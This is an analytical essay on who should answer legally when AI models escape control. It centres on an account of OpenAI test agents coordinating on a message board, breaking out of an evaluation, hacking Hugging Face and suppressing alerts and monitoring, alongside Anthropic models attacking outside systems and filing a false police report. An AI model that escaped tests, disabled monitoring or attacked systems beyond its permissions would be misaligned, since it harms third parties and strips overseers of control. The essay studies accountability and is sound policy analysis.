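By the time the leaders took charge on July 5, at least two groups of people had seen the message board. The responders had found it only eight days earlier. OpenAI says in its report that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The company accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

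The report doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical review, faults it for omitting the employees' reasoning. A likely explanation is that the evaluation was a hacking test, where a model scanning a network can appear to be following instructions. The team that saw the agents online in May may have thought something similar. People who work with experimental models routinely see odd behaviour, most of it harmless.

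In its enquiry on July 17, OpenAI asked the victim only whether OpenAI's data was safe, which is some evidence that the people handling security did not suspect their own agents. It would be difficult to call this wilful blindness, because the people in charge lacked the specific suspicion that the doctrine requires, and those who had seen the agents' behaviour had not tried to avoid seeing it. The warning did not reach anyone who both understood it and had the power to stop the tests.

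### The emails to executives

The New York Times described another warning, which did reach executives. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed them that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries part of the Times article.

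OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that it had slowed some of its research and knew it had to improve its safety work faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article. That reply doesn't really answer the two employees. The reporters had seen the emails, so somebody almost certainly sent a warning, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the word of two anonymous people.

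The emails suggest that OpenAI's failure went beyond escalation. The employees were asking for better monitoring, and an executive who turns that down to save time also chooses to know less about what the models are doing. The executives cited the schedule, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they wanted to avoid bad news for its own sake, though an officer who wanted to stay ignorant could have sent the same reply.

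It is not obvious which OpenAI executive should answer for a model escaping from a test. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. Brockman could say security was Stuckey's field. Stuckey could say the president had the power to slow down a launch, and Altman could say he had left the matter to both of them. The Times's account doesn't suggest that any of them has said this. But if a regulator had asked who was responsible, OpenAI might not have had a quick answer.

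Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with both top leaders and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. The complaints were mostly about outsiders stealing the company's secrets, so a director would not have learned from them that a model was about to break out. They do suggest that the company's problem was not a shortage of people willing to speak up.

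### The week that outsiders examined

OpenAI let independent researchers investigate the incident. Two employees of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models, spent a total of six days at the company's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to form their own view of what the agents had done and why. They found that 1,206 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that over 700 took part in the attack (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

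However, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That made sense for a study of the agents, because the attack happened that week. But it left out the sighting in May, the decision on June 27 and the response on July 5, which would show whether managers ignored a warning or never received one. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of those events and on what employees have told journalists.

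OpenAI says its outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, assisted its outside lawyers, which may let it claim privilege over some of the experts' work. It still published 37 pages about what had gone wrong, including dates that have since become awkward for it. An executive who personally faced a fine or prison over the incident might have fought to keep the June 27 decision out of the report, and her own lawyer would have advised her not to approve a sentence about what the company could have done earlier.

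### What a named officer could have changed

If OpenAI had appointed an officer in April 2026 and made her personally answerable for any model that escaped from a test, the team that saw the agents online in May would have known whom to tell. But telling her would have depended on whether they thought it mattered, and OpenAI says that nobody yet understood the wider implications. Her appointment alone would not have helped them understand, but she could have required staff to report any internet access that a test was supposed to block, however harmless it looked.

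By June 27 the choice was whether to interrupt a run. On-call staff are badly placed to decide this because they have to act quickly and will annoy their colleagues if they stop an important test for nothing. They also have little to lose personally from a disaster at another company two weeks later. An officer with more to lose could have required her approval to continue any run after this kind of alert. But she might well have let this one continue too, because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face, and if she had never heard about what happened in May, the alert would have looked like an isolated event.

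She would probably have had her best chance on July 7, when the evaluations restarted. By then the agents had taken over a shared service and crashed it, and the company had had to stop and repair the damage. An officer who had to approve the restart would have had time to ask what the agents had done and whether anybody had seen them do it before. If she asked widely enough, somebody from the May team or the June responders could have told her about the message board. She would then have known that the agents were helping each other, and that fixing one weakness might not contain them.

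This is close to what the PRA expected of Carlos Abarca at TSB. A regulator applying the same standard would ask whether the officer had questioned the engineers who told her the problem was fixed. But the need to question them is much easier to see in December than it was in July. The engineers had found a serious weakness and closed it, and many competent managers would have been satisfied.

The emails are a harder case for those who favour naming an executive. The employees already knew whom to warn. They wrote to people with the power to act, and those people put the schedule first. Making one of them the named executive would have changed nothing unless she also faced a penalty large enough to weigh against the pressure to launch on time. Such a penalty might have led her to agree to better monitoring, but it might also have led her to reply by phone to avoid leaving a written record.

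The events at OpenAI partly support both sides. Supporters of a named officer can point out that several people each saw part of the problem and nobody had the job of putting the parts together. Sceptics can point out that executives carried on after receiving a plain written warning, and can argue that a personal penalty would have given them a reason to discourage the next one. The case does not include the behaviour that sceptics predict most directly, which is an officer refusing to run a test because she fears the result. OpenAI ran the test, and its main failure was in how it handled what it saw along the way.

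At OpenAI, a dangerous-capability evaluation run without the usual safeguards led to the attack, whereas the evaluation in the earlier example took time and money but harmed nobody. OpenAI was clearly right to block the evaluation entirely while it rebuilt its systems. But an officer at another company who doesn't want to know whether her model can break into networks now has a respectable safety reason for not finding out. A regulator would have to ask whether she had tried to make the test safe and when she planned to run it.

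The officer's job description would also have mattered, because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Company frameworks focus mostly on the decision to release a model, although OpenAI's also required safeguards during development for models with the most dangerous capabilities. If the officer had answered only for releases, nobody would have needed her signature, and she could truthfully have said after the attack that the model was not her responsibility.

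### After the break-in

OpenAI acted much more firmly once the attack was public. On July 25 it stopped all work on the research model. In August it said that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own framework, and that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests.

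According to the Reuters report, the company also put Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, in charge of securing its internal systems, and in August he moved a quarter of its production engineers to that work. Few risk officers have the authority to do that. But he is also responsible for getting products out, so if security work delays a launch, he has to choose between two of his own jobs. The officer in the earlier example has to argue with her colleagues about a delay, so at least other people learn that there is a problem.

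These decisions show that OpenAI can look for bad news and act on it even at some disadvantage to itself, but not that it would have done so without outside scrutiny. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that by the end of August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents. California announced its own investigation in September. In the model's terms, outsiders were now much more likely to trace a future disaster to a particular person's decision. That may explain why OpenAI acted, but its leaders may also have been frightened by what their agents had done. Both explanations are plausible and hard to separate from outside the company.

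### Nobody sued by name

Two lawsuits filed after the best-documented escape of AI models so far name no executives, and neither seeks money from an individual. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by several nonprofits on November 12, is against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company that the foundation oversees. It also lists "Does 1-100", a standard placeholder that lets the state add people or companies later.

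The attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment. He also says that in the weeks before the attack, the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had got out. If managers ignored the signs, they knew about them, but if they missed them, the fault was in how they monitored the tests or passed on what they saw. The state can put off deciding which happened while it sues only the company, but it would soon have to decide if it wanted to punish a particular executive for acting despite what she knew.

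OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had been transparent and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But Bonta, the attorney general, says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

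They also differ over how OpenAI found out. Bonta writes that the company claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report says that its monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and that it linked the alert to the attack the next day by comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face. Even by OpenAI's account, the alert came six days after the main attack ended, and Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI realised it was responsible.

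The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI has told the state's investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, such as by the number of customers misled. Losing the profits and complying with the court's orders would probably hurt OpenAI more than the penalties.

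The figure of 80 also gives other companies a reason not to examine their own incidents too closely. OpenAI could report it only because it had gone back and counted, and the number now appears near the start of a lawsuit against it. Bonta also cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival that had counted less carefully would have given him less to quote. The state still has reason to consider such evidence, especially if the company kept two-thirds of the incidents from the public, but a court could reduce the penalty for incidents that a company found and reported itself.

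### What the other companies found

The Times reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside computers without the companies' knowledge. OpenAI's systems had the largest number of concerning incidents, including some that experts considered among the most serious. Kokotajlo, who now runs a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, blamed poor security and careless training at OpenAI but did not think the other companies were much better.

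The best-documented comparison is with Anthropic, where the evidence of its four incidents sat in logs that nobody had read. At OpenAI, people had seen what the agents were doing and had not stopped them. An officer at Anthropic could therefore have helped most by ordering a search of the logs, and one at OpenAI by making sure she was told what staff had already seen. A law that punished companies only for failing to run tests would have done little in either case, since both had run them.

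In their complaint, the nonprofits also describe later incidents outside hacking tests, including a false report to the police in Philadelphia, which officials there attributed to an Anthropic model. They allege that several companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of cases in which models had acted without human control. Many of these cases may turn out to be minor.

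These numbers depend partly on how much each company searched, so ranking the companies by them would be a mistake. Anthropic scanned hundreds of millions of transcripts, and OpenAI says it reviewed millions of records from past training and testing. A developer that searched only a thousand would probably have found nothing, and could truthfully have said so. To say that one company's models are safer than another's, an outsider needs to know how many records each company searched, what it searched for and who checked the results.

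Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it will collect logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". If the system works, an officer there will no longer be able to say that nobody had read the logs. But a system that reads hundreds of millions of transcripts will flag far more than one person can look at, so she will still need a rule about which findings come to her, and whoever sets that rule will decide which findings she sees.

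## What AI laws and proposals ask officers to know

Suppose two companies release similar AI models that can break into corporate networks without human help. An officer at one company knows this because she tested for it, while her counterpart at the other skipped the test. A law that leaves the second officer better off rewards her for not testing, whatever its intent. Almost none of the laws and proposals below would penalise either officer personally, so the last column mostly covers what the second officer's company gains.

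| Law or proposal | Whom it covers | Duty to test | Duty to report | Penalty | Who pays | Does not looking help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | To follow the company's own published framework | Within 15 days of discovering an incident | Up to $1 million per violation | Company | Yes, if the framework is vague. It also delays the deadline for reports |
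| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar companies with models developed or used in New York | Much as in California | Within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Company | Much as in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force; signing the code is voluntary) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, to a state-of-the-art standard | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Company | Little before release, but it can delay reports |
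| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Developers of very expensive models | Yes | Within 72 hours | Tied to the cost of training | Company | Little, because an officer had to describe what she had checked |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies | Internal controls and an outside audit | To a board committee | None stated | Nobody | Depends on what the auditor examines |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (proposed) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Indirect, through liability | Not its main purpose | Civil and criminal | Companies, perhaps individuals | Depends on what "reckless" means |
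| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Indirect, through liability | Not its main purpose | Damages | Company | Little |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yes, in a federal programme | Through the programme | $1 million a day | Company | No |

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Roughly, a risk is catastrophic if a model could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model.

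The duty to test therefore comes largely from the company's own promises. If a framework promises a hundred attempts to break into a network and the officer allows only ten, the state can fine the company. If a competitor's framework promises only "appropriate" tests of hacking ability, its officer can also allow ten attempts and argue that this was appropriate. For the same amount of testing, only the company that promised more risks a fine.

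Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The state could therefore learn of a research prototype like OpenAI's before any release, but the summaries will contain little if the company has not assessed the risks in depth.

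Under SB 53, the 15 days for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. If SB 53 had covered that incident, the 15 days would have started in August, and a company that never searched its logs would never have had a deadline.

SB 53 probably did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists reportable incidents that involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Both states also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack fits that description.

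As amended in 2026, New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the 72 hours start once the company has made a "determination" that an incident has occurred. If that were the only trigger, a company that found a suspicious log could delay the deadline by taking a month to determine what it meant. Under the version that New York's legislature passed in 2025, the 72 hours also started when a developer learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which left less room for delay.

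That 2025 version also prohibited large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements about safety, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Suppose the officer who skipped the test tells a journalist her company has no evidence that its model can break into networks. This is true, and she could say she did not know it was misleading. According to ZwillGen, SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk without requiring proof of knowledge. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but an officer who had refused to test the model might struggle to show that her statement was reasonable.

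SB 53's whistleblower rules are probably its most effective means of getting bad news to executives. RAISE has no such rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). SB 53 bars companies from punishing staff who work on safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or their managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that anyone accused in a report does not receive it.

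Warnings therefore reach an officer even if she would rather not hear them, in a form that a court could later examine. But these protections apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so nobody can use the channel at a company that employs no one to look for such risks.

### Two executives in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce "systemic" risks, those large enough to affect the European market as a whole. A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise state-of-the-art evaluations that try to bring out everything a model can do, so an officer who allowed only a few attempts would struggle to defend the test.

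The European Commission can fine a company for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act. Because negligence is enough, the company can't defend itself by saying it never learned what the test would have shown. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million, whereas California can seek only $1 million per violation. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, so it might discover the capability that the officer chose not to test for.

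The code's eighth commitment concerns who is responsible for systemic risk. A company can satisfy it by having a board committee oversee the risk and dividing the executive work between at least two people. Executives who run activities such as research and product development must manage the risks those activities create. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor that work and may not run research or product development.

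This division addresses a weakness of relying on one officer. An executive with two jobs, like Thibault Sottiaux at OpenAI, can delay a launch but has a reason not to. An independent risk officer has less to lose from a bad test result but may lack the power to stop a launch. With both, the risk officer can ask for the test, and the product executive can't later claim that someone else was responsible for safety. But the commitment sets no personal penalty for either officer.

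Signatories also promise to encourage staff to speak up. The code suggests that one sign of success is that employees say in an anonymous survey that they are comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey might reveal that staff have stopped bringing an officer bad news, which is hard to see from the documents alone.

As in California, the deadlines for incident reports depend on what the company has learned. A signatory must report a serious cyberattack within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. However, the code asks companies to look for incidents, for example in news reports and on social media. An officer who took this seriously might have read Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 and asked whether her company's agents were responsible.

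### The statement an officer would have signed

California's SB 1047 would have required a developer to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53.

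In the statement, the company had to assess the harm its model could cause and the risk that its precautions would fail. It also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance. This description had to include the material she had reviewed, the tests that supported the statement and the outsiders she had relied on, so an officer who had reviewed nothing would have had to admit it or lie.

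Carlos Abarca signed a much less informative statement at TSB. If he had had to describe his checks this way, the directors would have seen that he was relying on a supplier's hopeful letter and had not read the confirmations behind it. They might still have approved the migration, but they would have had an obvious question to ask.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have had the officer certify compliance under penalty of perjury. California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as if she knew it to be false, although an honest belief is still a defence. An officer who signed without checking would have taken a serious risk. She could have reduced that risk by qualifying every sentence until the statement meant very little. In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones.

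Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. He did not give the officer's signature as his reason for the veto, but SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. Its sponsors followed a state policy blueprint that favoured evidence-gathering and standard disclosures over detailed controls, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

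### The White House accord

Executives Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk personally signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls work, and the board committee receives reports from the internal and external auditors. The accord also raises the possibility of making these steps law later.

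Whether the officer gains by skipping the test depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who can ask why nobody tested the model for break-ins can report the answer to the board. If the directors ignore that red flag, a shareholder could use it against them under Delaware law. But if the company limits the audit to its existing controls, the auditor may confirm that they all work without mentioning the missing test.

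A company that publicly promised an outside audit and never held one might also be vulnerable to a deception claim. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee the next day that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could help hold AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The officer could avoid such a claim by arranging an audit, even a narrow one.

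In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A company can only delay reporting an incident it has found, so the warning puts more pressure on companies that search their logs than on those that don't.

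### Reckless, careless or simply liable

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when creators are liable for what they build. But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil fears an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be legally responsible.

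Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026 to fill this gap. Hawley had said the act would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both. Stanciuc instead describes liability for developers who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, a standard closer to negligence than recklessness.

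The description a court adopted would matter to an officer who had skipped the test. Criminal recklessness usually requires awareness of the risk, so an officer who had avoided every warning could have a defence. In civil suits, some courts also treat a person as reckless if she had reason to know facts that would have alerted a reasonable person to a grave danger. Under a requirement of reasonable limits, the officer would have to explain how she had decided what limits the model needed without finding out what it could do.

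The bill may also reach individuals. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy promised to make AI developers "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time", and only a person can go to prison. But Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill's targets as the developers and operators of agents, which are usually companies. To imprison an executive, a prosecutor would normally have to connect the crime to her own decisions and prove her state of mind, which would be harder if she had never seen a test result.

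The same month, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. For the two companies in the opening comparison, this would remove most of the legal difference between testing and not testing, because both would owe the victim compensation. The company that tested could still be better off, because it had a chance to fix the model before the harm occurred.

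The Future of Life Institute argues for its strict-liability bill partly on the grounds that companies hold the records of their design, training and safety decisions. A victim who can't see those records can't easily tell a careless developer from a careful one. Under strict liability the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, so an officer also gains less by keeping few records of those decisions.

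Other senators have proposed negligence rules. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would make developers liable when their "failure to exercise reasonable care" causes harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Harm normally counts as foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have foreseen it, so a developer that chose not to look for risks could still be liable.

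Hawley's 2025 bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers of very large models to take part in a federal evaluation programme before release. A developer that released a model without doing so would owe $1 million for each day it operated without clearance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The penalty would be for releasing a model without clearance, so if the officer's company launched three weeks early, it would owe $21 million even if the model never hurt anyone. The senators were pressing for a vote in September 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

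A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. An officer could still leave the logs unread, but she could no longer count on them being lost. This makes it more likely that someone will trace a disaster to her company, and in the earlier model a higher chance of being traced raises the expected penalty for ignorance, provided that penalty is not zero.

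### Should executives pay personally?

None of the American bills described here clearly makes one named executive answer for an AI company's risks. Giorgos Tsetis thinks this gap is indefensible. He argues that AI leaders stand to make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else, while a fine on the company is often a small fraction of its value and becomes an ordinary business expense. He points out that an executive who misstates revenue to investors can already be held personally responsible, but an executive whose decision contributes to a cyberattack risks very little.

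Tsetis says he wants the AI companies he has invested in to succeed. His support for stricter rules is more persuasive because they could reduce the value of his shares. But he also thinks accountability would make people trust the products more, and he would profit from that.

His strongest point is perhaps that a company may pay a fine five years after a bad decision, when the officer who made it has sold her shares and left. Shareholders who had no part in the decision then bear the cost, whereas a personal penalty can still apply to the officer in her next job.

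Tsetis would punish leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems or underfund their safety teams, as well as those who ignore warnings or hide problems. Only the funding rule would apply to an officer who never sets up an evaluation team, and a court would have to decide how much funding is enough. A company could also spend heavily on safety research and still cancel the one test that might delay a launch.

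The usual political argument against new AI rules is that they would help China catch up, a point several Republican senators emphasised at Hawley's hearing. The argument concerns cost and delay in general, and it does not obviously count more against penalties for executives than against penalties for companies. It might even favour personal liability if that replaced some of the slower controls.

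A more specific objection is that the officer may not bear the penalty herself. American companies commonly agree to cover their executives' legal costs and buy insurance for what the company can't cover. If an insurer pays a $500,000 fine, the officer loses mainly time and reputation. A legislature could forbid insurance against such fines, as British regulators do for their own. Prison is harder to insure against, but it is also the penalty for which lawmakers and juries are most likely to demand proof that the officer knew about the risk.

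This is the main difficulty with threats like the one in Murphy's headline. People accept prison more readily for an executive who knowingly released a dangerous model than for one who failed to commission a test. The harshest personal penalties therefore tend to require proof that the executive knew of the danger, which is the requirement that most rewards ignorance. The American food and drug cases are an exception, but the sentences were short, and even a three-month sentence divided the judges.

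Companies might also appoint someone to take the blame. A developer could give the title to a compliance manager who can neither order a test nor stop a release, and pay her well for the risk. SB 1047 would have made this harder by requiring the person who signed to be at least as senior as the chief technology officer.

### From "knowingly" to "failed to test"

"Knowingly" is the clearest example of a legal term that gives companies a reason not to look for problems. "Discovers" and "determines" can have the same effect in a reporting rule, because the duty begins only once the company has found something or reached a conclusion. Even a duty to disclose "any assessments" is lighter for a company that makes none. These terms are sensible, since nobody can report an incident they have never heard of, but they cause a problem when no other rule requires the company to look.

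Suppose a legislature replaced an offence of knowingly releasing a model that can break into corporate networks with one of releasing a model without testing for that ability. The officer who never set up an evaluation team would go from innocent to guilty. So would a colleague who cancelled the test because she sincerely thought the engineer's warning was another false alarm. Prosecutors would no longer need evidence from her emails or from a disaster, only proof that the model was on the market and that the test had not happened.

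But replacing the old offence with the new one would also let off an officer who ran the test, read that the model could break into networks and released it anyway. The legislature would therefore need to keep the old offence and add the new one. It would also need to make the penalty for skipping the test large enough that officers did not prefer it to the risk of knowing. An officer who faced ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a dangerous model, but only a $10,000 fine for skipping the test, might skip the test and pay the fine.

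The new offence's effectiveness would also depend on how the statute defines a test. A statute can require tests for break-ins and help with pathogens, but few legislators would have thought to include false reports to the police. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a duty to test for emergent capabilities, including the ability to act as an agent. This duty would cover more, but it is hard to prove that someone failed to test for an ability that nobody had yet imagined.

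The law would also have to specify when to test. A duty that began at release would not have applied to the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Hawley's subcommittee that Congress should consider giving qualified independent researchers employee-level access throughout development (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). An officer could then still decline to run a test, but the researchers might run it themselves.

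## Rules that make finding out the safer choice

A duty to test makes it riskier for executives not to look for problems. Lawmakers can also make looking safer, for example by protecting people who report problems. American aviation rules do some of both. A 2015 rule requires airlines to name an accountable executive for safety, and since 1975 pilots have been able to report many of their own mistakes with little fear of punishment.

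### An executive who controls the money

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sets out this executive's role in *Safety Management Systems* (2025). She must have final authority over the company's operations and control its money and staff. She signs the safety policy, reviews the company's safety performance and orders action when it is poor. These requirements make it harder for a company to appoint someone just to take the blame.

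In the earlier model, this raises h, the chance that someone traces a disaster to the officer, because she can't say that a colleague refused to pay for the test. But the rule sets no personal penalty for her, so the higher h may change little. The person who controls the money is also likely to profit from launching on time.

The rule requires the company to look for hazards rather than leaving that decision to the accountable executive. The company must audit its operations, investigate incidents and run a confidential system for employees to report hazards. If it finds a hazard that another organisation could fix, it must tell that organisation. An AI company under the same rule would have to warn a contractor about a fault in the contractor's test environment.

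### What a pilot's report protects

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System after the investigation showed how little information people in aviation were sharing.

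NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, receives the reports. Its staff stamp the date on the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, send that part back as a receipt and keep no copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA says in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) that NASA has never breached this confidentiality. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars the system's analysts from also working for the FAA or an airline.

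If a pilot descends to the wrong altitude by mistake, climbs back and files a report with NASA that night, the FAA can't use the report against her. If a controller has also reported her, the FAA can still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. She loses this protection if she descended on purpose, hit another aircraft or showed that she was not competent to fly, or if the FAA found another violation by her in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names.

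She has ten days to report a violation, counted from when it happened or from when she became aware of it "or should have been aware". Unlike under most American AI laws, a company that never searched its logs could therefore miss a deadline it did not know about.

The system lowers K, the penalty for knowing, for the person who reports. According to AOPA, pilots often file mainly to get this protection. This gaming seems fairly harmless, because NASA gets the information whatever the motive. But pilots can still describe events in the way that suits them best, and the number of reports depends on how worried pilots are as well as how often things go wrong.

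An AI engineer who had left a test machine connected to the internet could use a similar system, as could the staff who saw OpenAI's agents online in May 2026, before the agents had harmed any outside company. The accountable executive would and should benefit much less from it, because cancelling a test before a launch is deliberate.

### Boeing's ten-second test

Confidential reporting did not bring the FAA the most important test result about Boeing's 737 MAX. A system called MCAS could push the plane's nose down in response to a faulty signal from a single sensor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds.

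Four Boeing employees who knew of this result were also authorized to check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* quotes the staff's explanation that "there was no specific requirement to do so".

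Boeing had run the test but had no duty to pass on the result, so a duty to test would have made no difference. An AI company that must run evaluations but can choose which results to send to its regulator could also withhold what it finds.

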